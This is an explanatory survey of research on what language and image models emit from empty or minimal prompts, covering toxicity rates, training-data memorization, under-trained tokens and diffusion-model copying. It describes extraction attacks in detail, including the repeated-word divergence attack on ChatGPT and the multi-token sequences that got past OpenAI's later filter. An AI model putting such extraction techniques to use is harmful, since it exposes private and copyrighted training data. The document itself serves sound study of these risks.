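Gehman and colleagues measured this in 2020 on five models. They gave each model only its start-of-document token or the nearest equivalent, generated 10,000 snippets of up to 20 tokens, and scored them for toxicity with Perspective, the detector they also used on web pages. To estimate the highest score to expect among n snippets, they drew n at random from each model's pool 1,000 times and averaged the highest scores. This average passed 0.5 within 100 snippets for all five models and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

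A measure based on the worst of n outputs rises with n, so it sounds more alarming than the rate for a single output. For the small version of GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic snippet in 25 was 33%. Solving 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.33 gives a rate per snippet, q, of about 1.6%, or one in 63. The detector called 4.3% of pages in GPT-2's training data toxic, but a snippet is much shorter than a page, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether the model produces more or less toxic text than its training data contains.

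The detector is also less reliable on GPT-2's outputs, where its scores correlated with the researchers' own ratings at 0.65, compared with 0.83 for web pages. A worst-of-n measure will tend to capture the detector's worst mistakes along with the worst outputs.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the data is responsible. The researchers gave one copy of GPT-2 extra training on non-toxic web pages and another copy extra training on toxic ones. The chance of at least one toxic snippet in 25 fell from 33% to 9% with the non-toxic pages and rose to 93% with the toxic ones. Those figures correspond to about 0.4% and 10% per snippet. The copies differed only in the pages used for the extra training, yet one produced toxic text more than 25 times as often as the other. The researchers didn't trace the snippets to particular pages, so it isn't known from this experiment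 whether the models copied toxic passages or recombined material from several.

Even a single label can change how toxic a model's outputs are on average. CTRL, one of the five models, was built to receive a label for the type of text before it starts writing. Its weights stayed the same, but its unprompted outputs were clearly less toxic after the Wikipedia label than after the label for general web links. The difference mostly disappeared when half a sentence from a web page followed the label.

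GPT-2 was also more likely to produce toxic text when given half-sentences, even ones that the detector rated as non-toxic. With these prompts, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 was 47%, compared with 33% for no prompt at all. The source of the prompts explains the increase. The researchers had oversampled toxic sentences and cut each sentence in two, so a clean first half often came from a sentence with a toxic second half. Some of the non-toxic prompts that led to the most toxic output contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. In the sum, these contexts have a high P(harmful | c), even though nothing in them is offensive.

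Later models show the same unevenness. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran each prompt 100 times and found toxic output rare overall in both LLaMA and OLMo. Yet one unfinished phrase about a politician's supporters produced it 27 times in LLaMA and three times in OLMo. A toxicity rate can therefore change a great deal if either the model or the set of prompts changes.

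### Verbatim text from GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) looked for exact copies instead. The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from the largest GPT-2, in three batches of 200,000. Two batches had no prompt beyond the start token. In one of these, the researchers started with a very high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens to make the openings more varied. Each sample in the third batch began with five to ten tokens of web text.

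There were too many samples to check by hand, 600,000 in all, so the researchers ranked them. The obvious measure is perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 90%, the perplexity would be about 1.1. Memorized text should have very low perplexity, but so does repetitive text, because a phrase becomes highly predictable after a few repetitions. This kind of degenerate text made up most of the many false alarms.

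Comparing perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as how much the compression program zlib can shrink the text, worked better. Zlib shrinks repeated phrases a lot but strings of random characters very little. If GPT-2 assigns low perplexity to a string of random characters, the model has probably memorized it. The researchers found memorized text in 59 of 100 unprompted samples that they picked with the zlib comparison, compared with nine of 100 that they picked by perplexity alone.

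"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" examined 1,800 GPT-2 samples by searching the web for matches, and OpenAI checked the samples against the training data. These checks identified 604 distinct memorized passages, 331 of them from the two batches generated without a prompt.

A third of the inspected samples contained copied text, but the researchers had picked the most suspicious ones, so that isn't the rate for GPT-2's outputs in general. The 604 copied samples are 0.1% of the 600,000 generated, which is a very loose lower bound because the other 598,200 were never inspected. That count also leaves out repeats. In an initial run of 200,000 unprompted samples, several hundred, or more than one in a thousand, were copies of the same page, the user guidelines of a video-streaming site called Vaughn Live.

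Most of the 604 passages were harmless, such as news headlines, error logs, licences and lists. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, put the share with names or contact details of people and companies at about 13%. The researchers had no category for abusive text, but a few of their examples come close to it:

- GPT-2 produced an invented chat about transgender rights between two real people, whose usernames appear online only in private logs that leaked during the GamerGate harassment campaign.
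- It reproduced details of a real murder and named as the killer someone who had been a victim in an unrelated shooting.
- One sample began with the memorized biography of a pornography producer and went on to describe a fashion model as a pornographic actress.

Each of these examples combines memorized fragments with something false. An exact-match search would find the fragments but miss the defamation. The examples come from the full set of samples, which includes some generated from short web-text prompts, so some of the examples may have been prompted.

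GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web, so taking down a page does not stop models already trained on it from reproducing its text.

Results from GPT-2 could overstate or understate how much current models memorize. OpenAI ran the training data through GPT-2 about 12 times, which gave it many chances to memorize. But GPT-2 was far smaller than current models, and larger models memorize more. In a separate test on web links repeated many times in one document, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none of them.

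### Tracing every output to the training data

OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, and Carlini and colleagues could check only the outputs that already looked suspicious. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked every output they generated. They used three base models with public training data and built a searchable index of each corpus. The largest index covers about 6 trillion tokens and takes up 52 terabytes.

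The first model, Comma, has 7 billion weights and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mix of two-thirds Danish text, from a corpus called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3, most of which was crawled from the web. Barmina and colleagues compared DFM Decoder with both of its corpora and the other two models with one corpus each, which makes four pairs of model and corpus.

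They tested each pair in five settings:

- no prompt except the start-of-document token
- one very common word
- an everyday sentence from a public collection
- a sentence from a source that resembles the training data but isn't in it
- a prefix attack with the first 50 tokens of a training document

The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the training data to keep the third and fourth settings from becoming prefix attacks. They generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting.

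Barmina and colleagues measured copying in several ways, including the average length of the longest match and the share of outputs that match in full. The clearest measure of long copies is the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens somewhere in the corpus, excluding matches that only repeat one phrase. Matches this long are unlikely to occur by chance, because the test sentences, which people wrote and are not in the corpora, matched about seven tokens on average and never more than 49.

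| Setting | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Prefix attack | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

To compare what a model does without provocation with what an attack can make it do, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

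PM = f_p ÷ (f_p + f_c)

Here f_p is the rate in one of the first four settings and f_c is the rate under the prefix attack. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.5 when the two rates are equal and higher when the model copies more without the attack than with it. OLMo 3 scores 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, with no prompt and 0.08 with everyday sentences. The score is only useful alongside the two rates because it doesn't measure how much the model copies. Two rates of 0.2% give the same 0.5 as two rates of 20%.

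In three of the four pairs, an empty prompt led to at least as much long copying as the attack did. The exception was DFM Decoder on the Common Pile, because without a prompt the model mostly wrote Danish, which can't match a corpus of English text. Prompting it with one English word raised the copying rate from 1.9% to 6.5%.

An empty prompt can outperform an attack that supplies 50 tokens of real training text. The attack takes those tokens from a randomly chosen document, and a model has memorized few of its training documents. The output continued the prompt's source document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. With an empty prompt, the model most often produces the openings that were most common in training, which are also the ones it is most likely to have memorized.

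The prefix results also show that copying is concentrated in a minority of contexts. Under the attack, with ten outputs per prompt, OLMo 3 produced a long match in 9.0% of its outputs. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 61% would have produced at least one match, but only 22% did. The simple formula for rare events therefore works for repeated draws from one prompt but overstates how many different prompts will ever produce a match.

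### What the matches contain

Very little of the matched text was sensitive. Barmina and colleagues selected 100 matched outputs per model and setting, taking full matches first and then the longest partial matches. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted these into categories, which the researchers checked. Without a prompt, 72 of the 100 for OLMo 3 were coding exercises and other code. For Comma, about half were licences and code, and many of the rest were pages built from a template. DFM Decoder's matches in Dynaword were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, such as auction and rental announcements.

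OLMo 3's figure of 41.4% needs a qualification because about 82% of its unprompted outputs looked like code, which is repetitive. Among the outputs in ordinary language, 8.7% had a long match, compared with 6.3% under the prefix attack, a much smaller gap than the one across all outputs. Only seven of OLMo 3's 10,000 unprompted outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched the corpus from beginning to end.

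Duplicates explain many of the matches but not all. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, the longest match began with 50 tokens that occur exactly once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% under the attack. For DFM Decoder on Dynaword, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%. OLMo 3 had 0.4% in both settings because Dolma 3 contains many near-identical documents, which means few of the matched passages occur just once. When the limit is raised to fewer than ten copies, OLMo 3's figures are 30.0% unprompted and 4.4% under the attack.

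These rare matches matter most for harmful material. A licence may occur thousands of times, but an abusive post or someone's leaked address may occur only once, so removing duplicates wouldn't remove it. Dull passages can also occur only once, such as a newspaper notice that follows a standard form but names a particular house. Barmina and colleagues didn't sort the rare matches separately, so it isn't known how many of them would matter to anyone.

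Their results apply to base models only. They warn that post-training could change the tendency to copy in either direction.

### Assistants without their chat template

Kwon and Zou ran the closest thing to this test on post-trained models. They prompted 16 open models from four families (GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) without the chat template. The prompts came from a set of 36 short, topic-free texts, such as a filler word followed by a comma, a vague offer to discuss something, or a punctuation mark. They collected 16,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens from each model, for a total of 256,000.

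The most common topics differed by model family. More than half of GPT-OSS's outputs were about programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Llama's most frequent subject was literature (9.1%). DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the others did (4.6%), and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training data included many such exams. This is plausible and consistent with the coding exercises in OLMo 3's outputs, but nobody outside the company can check it.

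Even these prompts influenced what the models wrote about. Phrases that sound like the start of an article led to more text about medicine and biology, while punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming. The share of each topic therefore depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the models.

Degenerate text appeared in 6.8% of outputs overall, ranging from 1.9% of DeepSeek's outputs to 10.3% of Qwen's. In more than 96% of cases, once an output began repeating, the repetition continued until the output reached its maximum length. Some of the repeated phrases contained links to social media accounts. Most of the links were invented or dead, but one Llama output included a Facebook link and an Instagram link that led to real personal accounts in January 2026.

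That is a privacy leak, but a single case in 256,000 outputs is weak evidence of a general problem. The links almost certainly came from the training data, since a model is unlikely to guess two working addresses by chance. Another output, from DeepSeek, was formatted like a saved ChatGPT conversation, with a mathematics question and an answer labelled as coming from GPT. Without the training data, Kwon and Zou couldn't tell whether it was a memorized training example or an imitation of the format.

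### What the chat template changes

With the template in place, the model receives the template's markers even when the user types nothing, so the context is no longer empty. Post-training uses many examples in this format, nearly all with a polite and relevant answer after the last marker. In the sum, the template fixes c to "a reply from a helpful assistant", and most web text no longer contributes. This is why the model usually responds to a contentless message by asking what the user wants.

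The template narrows outputs even when the user gives a topic. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without the template. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while answers without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The experiment used one harmless request and measured variety, so it doesn't show how much harmful text a template prevents.

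The protection a chat template gives depends on who controls the input. Users of a commercial chatbot normally can't remove its template, but anyone who downloads an open model can. A template also works only while the output stays in the assistant's usual pattern. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) lists sexually explicit text among the training data recovered from ChatGPT by an attack that relied on repeated words.

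### Ordinary prompts

Assistants also copy when people use them normally, though mostly in small pieces. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 everyday writing tasks to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all released in 2024. The developers hadn't disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. They measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared there. The average was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model.

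Fifty characters is only about a line of text, and many of the matches were stock phrases that anyone might write. Two comparisons suggest that memorization still plays a part. Short stories and explanations that people wrote for the same prompts had less overlap, with a median of zero. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for events after it.

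Long copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes and 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing.

These figures can't be compared directly with those of Barmina and colleagues, who used a threshold of 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. But both studies suggest that normal requests mostly produce short or commonplace matches, and that only a small percentage of outputs contain a long one.

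Hidden instructions reduced average copying more than they reduced long copied passages. When Aerni and colleagues added the instructions that Anthropic used in its chat product, overlap fell slightly, but matches longer than about 100 characters were as common as before. Instructions that explicitly discouraged copying cut the Llama models' overlap from around 16% to around 6%, but some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

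### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how often an empty prompt brings up harmful training material in a current model. Barmina and colleagues and Aerni and colleagues measured copying, whatever the content. Topics were the focus for Kwon and Zou, who removed some sensitive words from their dataset before releasing it and warn that offensive text may remain, but give no rate. If 0.01% of their outputs were harmful, that would be about 26 outputs.

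Research on toxicity has the opposite limitation. Gehman and colleagues scored unprompted outputs for toxicity but didn't trace them, and their models date from 2020 or earlier. Newer work tends to start from prompts with some content. For example, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) studies which words and sentence structures trigger toxic outputs, but it doesn't cover empty or nearly empty prompts.

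A team could test this directly with existing tools by generating unprompted outputs from OLMo 3, scoring them for harmful content, and searching Dolma 3 for the source of each one that scored high. The main obstacle is the number of samples needed. If 18% of outputs are ordinary language and 0.1% of those are harmful, 10,000 outputs would contain about two harmful ones, and collecting a hundred would take more than half a million outputs. That is about three times as many as Barmina and colleagues traced in their study, so the test would be expensive but feasible.

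Such a search would find only text copied from the training data. For studying harmful text that is new but reflects that data, the best template is still the 2020 experiment that gave the same GPT-2 model extra training on either toxic or non-toxic pages. A modern version would train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one of them without the toxic pages, and compare what they write from the start token alone.

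## Repeated words and under-trained tokens

Post-training normally stops an assistant from continuing web text, even when the user types almost nothing. Repeating a word hundreds of times can undo this, and in 2023 it made ChatGPT produce passages of its training data. Models can also behave erratically when a prompt contains an under-trained token, one that is in the vocabulary but hardly appeared in training. Prompts containing these tokens have so far produced little training text, but the tokens are some evidence of what a company crawled.

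### Divergence in ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, which at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The researchers asked it to repeat short random strings and keep writing, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens were part of a 50-token passage that also appeared in nine terabytes of public web text. The figure was about 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat format.

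They then asked the assistant to keep repeating one word. It did so several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, a change the researchers call divergence. The new text was often nonsense, but 3% of its tokens were copied, about 150 times the earlier rate. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own summary, gives a rate of over 5% for the most effective setting. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

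Post-training had made this text harder to extract but had not removed it. When the researchers ran a prefix attack using the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, the chat model completed only 3.5% of them, while the Instruct model completed 75%. A developer who tested only the chat model, and used only this attack, would have concluded that the model had memorized very little.

The recovered material included sexually explicit text, dating websites, and content about guns and war. The paper gives no counts for these, and it doesn't list hate speech or other abuse as a category. Explicit text came up particularly when the repeated word was explicit, and words connected with literature brought up novels and poems. The prompt therefore had some influence on the topic, and these results don't show how often a neutral word would bring up explicit text.

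The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers, then checked whether each detail appeared in their web collection. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs they tested. If that share applies to all 15,000, it amounts to about 2,500 outputs, yet they mention only "dozens of individuals". They also counted fax numbers and web addresses as personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

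### What OpenAI changed

The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published after 90 days. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that by then OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated one token many times. ChatGPT also began to flag requests for endless repetition as a violation of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

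These measures stopped the known attack but left the memorized text in the model. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' warning that other attacks, perhaps quite unlike theirs, could exploit the same weakness. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood, security engineers at Dropbox, found that repeated sequences of more than one token got past the filter and still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge and reproduce memorized text. OpenAI extended the filter to such sequences on 29 January.

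Later work suggests that the underlying problem persisted despite both filters. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples from commercial assistants with two attacks that undo the effects of post-training. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that extraction was still a risk in August and September 2025, despite safeguards in the models and the products around them. That study concerned copyrighted books, so it is weak evidence about abusive material, and newer assistants have replaced the ones it tested.

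### Why repetition may act like a new document

The 2023 paper tentatively suggests that a long run of one word has the same internal effect on the model as the marker developers put between documents when they join them into one long training sequence. The text after a marker is unrelated to the text before it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text. If the repeated word had the same effect, the model would ignore its instructions and begin a new document.

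*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen. The explanation depends on attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. An attention layer updates a token's list by mixing in information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that add up to 1. Models learn to put a large share of the weight on the first token when it isn't needed elsewhere, because that token contributes little information. Researchers call the first token an attention sink, and models need it to write fluently.

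For this to work, the model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, the first attention layer does this indirectly. Its components give more weight to other tokens than to the one they are updating, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives its list a distinctive pattern. In an early layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this pattern by adding very large values to the list. Later layers then give that token a lot of attention.

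A long run of one word produces the same pattern. Suppose a prompt has k other tokens followed by n copies of the word, and the layer weights them all equally. The other tokens' share of the weight is

k ÷ (k + n)

With ten other tokens and 1,000 copies, that share is about 1%. The remaining 99% goes to copies of one token, which all contribute the same information in the first layer, so the result is almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as the number of copies grows, even when the weights are unequal. The sink neurons then respond to the repeated words as well, later layers give them far too much attention, and the output diverges.

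Producing a sink took about 450 copies in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. When Yona and colleagues switched off the sink neurons, the large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. They also wrote a patch that lets only the first token trigger the neurons. In their example, a patched Llama 1 kept repeating the word instead of diverging. The patch changed scores on general benchmarks by less than two percentage points in the three models they tested. These results are good evidence that the sink neurons cause the divergence in these models.

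### How well the explanation fits

The account helps explain why the 2023 attack worked only with single-token words. In a two-token word, each token can attend to a different token beside it, so the pattern of a first token shouldn't appear. Consistent with this, after GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had seen about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, the probability of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions.

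The Dropbox result is harder to explain because those sequences had more than one token. Yona and colleagues found that a single component of Llama 2's first attention layer often handles a whole group of tokens, and that two different tokens from the same group can set off the sink neurons. The Dropbox sequences may have worked this way, but outsiders can't examine the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check. Even in Llama 2, some words never produced a sink however often they were repeated.

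The step from diverging to copying is less well understood, and Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how attention sinks lead a model to reveal training data. Their main example comes from Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. After 50 repetitions of a common word, it wrote a few sentences about 3D printing that resemble a web page in its training set but use different wording. This is weak evidence of memorization, since a model could easily write such sentences without having memorized the page. In the 2023 study, LLaMA 7B also diverged, and its internal signals for the repeated word came to resemble those for the start-of-document token, but it didn't emit training data.

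A model that has diverged may behave as if it had received a document beginning with the repeated word. Base models copy training text fairly often after a one-word prompt, so we would then expect some copying. This would also explain why the most effective word made ChatGPT produce 164 times as much training text as the least effective. But it doesn't explain why LLaMA 7B copied nothing.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues found that a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token precedes copied text, and they built an attack that maximizes this uncertainty. Repetition may therefore be one of several ways to cause the same failure. The two accounts are compatible, because misplaced attention could well make the next token harder to predict. A direct test would take a model with public training data, apply the patch, and measure whether copying falls along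 with divergence.

### How a vocabulary comes to contain unfamiliar tokens

Before training a language model, developers need a tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a collection of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 tokens or more. A long phrase can become a single token if it occurs often enough.

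Developers often build a tokenizer from a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the model, or reuse another developer's tokenizer. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data may therefore be almost absent from the model's, leaving its token under-trained. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in more than 20 models and found them in every one, typically making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. They counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% in prompts designed to make the model repeat it.

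A comparison between two models that share a tokenizer supports this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens among the 993 most suspicious. They confirmed 178 in OLMo 7B, which was trained on different data.

An under-trained token causes trouble when the model reads it and when it has to write it. Each token starts with a list of random numbers, which training adjusts whenever the token appears. If the token never appears, its numbers stay near their random values or shrink toward zero, so the model receives a word with practically no meaning. Training also lowers the probability of tokens that are never the correct next one, which leaves the model almost unable to write such a token even when a user asks for it. When given one in a prompt, the model may invent a meaning, substitute another word or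 repeat itself.

### Spam in OpenAI's Chinese vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o in 2024 and used it in later models, including GPT-5. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a May 2024 magazine article reporting that more than 90 of the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined all of the tokens longer than two Chinese characters, about 1,660. A panel of six experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, a label that covers anything undesirable, uncommon or useless, including phrases that only offer free videos. Gambling (459 tokens) and adult content (219) alone account for 41% of the tokens examined.

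The corresponding share was 1% for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17% for DeepSeek's. Software labelled those vocabularies and people labelled OpenAI's, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may indicate cleaner data. But it can't have had many Chinese tokens of this length to pollute, which weakens this evidence. Llama 3's vocabulary, which extends GPT-4's, has only about 100.

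Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to repeat and explain the tokens. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of polluted ones, and it explained 88% of the normal tokens and 44% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated all of them, so the failures come from the tokens and not from the phrases themselves.

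When GPT models received a polluted token, they tended to write other polluted tokens. This is the closest that under-trained tokens come to resurfacing in this research. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation, using a news page in mC4, a public multilingual web dataset. Most of the page is ordinary, but its beginning and end are full of spam, including one gambling phrase that occurs 67 times. A blocklist of web addresses would miss such a page, and a model trained on many of them would learn that these phrases occur together.

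They then tried to estimate how much spam GPT-4o trained on. Byte-pair encoding generally creates more frequent tokens first, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency. When they tested this method on mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they used a token that spells the name of a Japanese adult film actress. Its position implied that it made up 0.000085% of the data. They divided this by the token's share of the text on web pages that mention her, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data.

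That estimate is fragile because the division multiplies the first figure by nearly 6,000, so any error in the token's share of those pages carries over to the estimate. As a check, the researchers added pages about the actress to a public dataset at a rate of 0.5% and built a new tokenizer, which placed her name at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in OpenAI's. A rate of 0.5% could therefore produce the observed vocabulary, but so might a different mix of pages.

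Their most striking claim, that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", probably results from how they measured it. The two tokens are almost adjacent in the vocabulary, so their estimated frequencies should be nearly equal. But the formula also multiplies by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which alone gives a factor of 2.5.

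### What a vocabulary can prove

A token in the vocabulary is good evidence that the string was common in the data used to build the tokenizer, but it doesn't show how many pages contained the string. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to a single document that repeated the same text. But one document is very unlikely to be the source of OpenAI's 678 gambling and adult tokens, so the tokenizer's data almost certainly included a lot of poorly filtered Chinese spam.

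The models may not have trained on those pages themselves, because a developer can build a tokenizer from a raw crawl and filter the training data afterwards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, for example, the open model of that name uses an extended version of GPT-4o's vocabulary, but the company filtered its training data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge. The document doesn't say whether the filters also removed pornography or gambling.

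In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) looked for more direct evidence in the model's published weights. About 936 tokens, mostly reserved markers and unused bytes, had very small values, which suggests that they never appeared in training. Many of the Chinese spam tokens, by contrast, had unusually large values. Readers objected that the size of these values also depends on details of training that OpenAI hasn't described, so it can't prove whether a token appeared in the training data.

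Finke's other test is more convincing. Finke asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens and name their language, four times for each token. All the models recognised one phrase that advertises free explicit videos, though they failed on many of the others. A model can't learn what a token means without training on text that contains it, so the phrase was very probably in the training data. Finke also found that the recognised tokens tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where such phrases appear both in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block. The models might therefore have learned an explicit phrase from one of these lists rather than from a pornographic page.

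If anything, the erratic answers suggest that the models did not train heavily on the spam, because a model trained on a phrase thousands of times should at least be able to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tokens appeared in the first phase of GPT models' training but not in later ones. That is possible, but in the 2023 experiments post-training left ChatGPT's memorized passages largely intact, so it seems unlikely to have erased the meaning of common phrases. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI removed most of the spam after building the tokenizer.

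## Image generators given an empty or meaningless prompt

An image generator can return a picture even when the prompt is empty. In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the picture depends on random noise and on what the model learned from its training images as a whole. It is unlikely to copy a single photograph, because large models usually reproduce one only when given a specific caption. Some newer products seem to interpret the prompt with a language model first, which can turn a meaningless string into a detailed request.

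### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in pictures that software has made noisy. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the rule for mixing the two:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a varies between 1 (no noise) and 0 (only noise), and training reduces the squared error of the network's estimate.

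The program typically generates a picture by removing the noise in about 50 steps, making a new estimate at each one. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which it expands at the end.

When training minimizes squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the pictures that could be under the noise. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) proves that an ideal model with no caption starts close to the average of the whole training set, which presumably looks like a blur. Each later step starts from a slightly clearer picture that fits fewer possibilities, until only one is left, and without a caption, chance details of the noise determine which one.

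### What guidance does with an empty caption

Pictures made this way don't always follow their captions closely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in a paper of that name. During training, software removes the caption from some examples at random, usually 10% of them according to *Scene Graph Conditioning in Latent Diffusion* (2023). *DiG-IN* (2023) explains that in Stable Diffusion the encoded empty string takes the caption's place. The same network therefore learns to estimate noise both with and without a caption, and at each step of generation the program combines the two estimates:

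e = e(empty) + w[e(caption) − e(empty)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the estimates with and without the caption, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. A common setting for w is 7.5. If the estimate at one point in the picture is 0.20 without the caption and 0.24 with it, the guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04, or 0.50.

When the user's caption is empty, the two estimates are identical and the bracket is zero. The rule reduces to e = e(empty) for any value of w, so the picture comes from the model's unguided distribution. This is the closest equivalent to giving a language model only its start-of-document token. The model was trained on many empty captions, so this input isn't unusual for it.

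Guidance also makes outputs less varied but better on average, much as a low temperature does in other generative models. Pictures from an empty prompt should therefore vary more than guided ones, and more of them should look wrong. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) shows that newer generators using flow matching, a related method, follow the same rule with a "null label" in place of the caption, so the same applies to them.

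The text encoder represents a string of random characters differently from an empty prompt, so the model's predictions with and without the prompt are not exactly equal, and the guidance weight w multiplies the difference. But *No Training, No Problem* (2024) found that guidance works about as well when a condition unrelated to the picture replaces the empty caption. This suggests that a meaningless prompt has nearly the same effect as an empty one, at least in models where nothing interprets the prompt first.

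### How often image models copy

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) first tested small models that had no captions. A model trained on 300 celebrity portraits produced mostly near-copies of them. With 3,000 portraits, clear copies were infrequent, and with the full collection, the closest matches were similar faces but different pictures. They also used a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to generate 1,000 pictures for each of 100 categories, and found no significant copying.

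Stable Diffusion copied training images even though it had trained on far more of them. The researchers gave version 1.4 the captions of 9,000 random training images and compared the results with 12 million training images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 on a similarity measure, a level at which they saw many copied objects and backgrounds. Their search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher. None of the outputs matched the image whose caption had prompted it. Some copies depended instead on a stock phrase, such as one from the titles of wall prints that produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

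Nasr and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting only near-identical copies of whole images. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, and flagged the caption if at least ten of those pictures were nearly identical to one another. From 175 million generated pictures, they confirmed 109 copied training images. Most of these appeared at least 100 times in the training data, and 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

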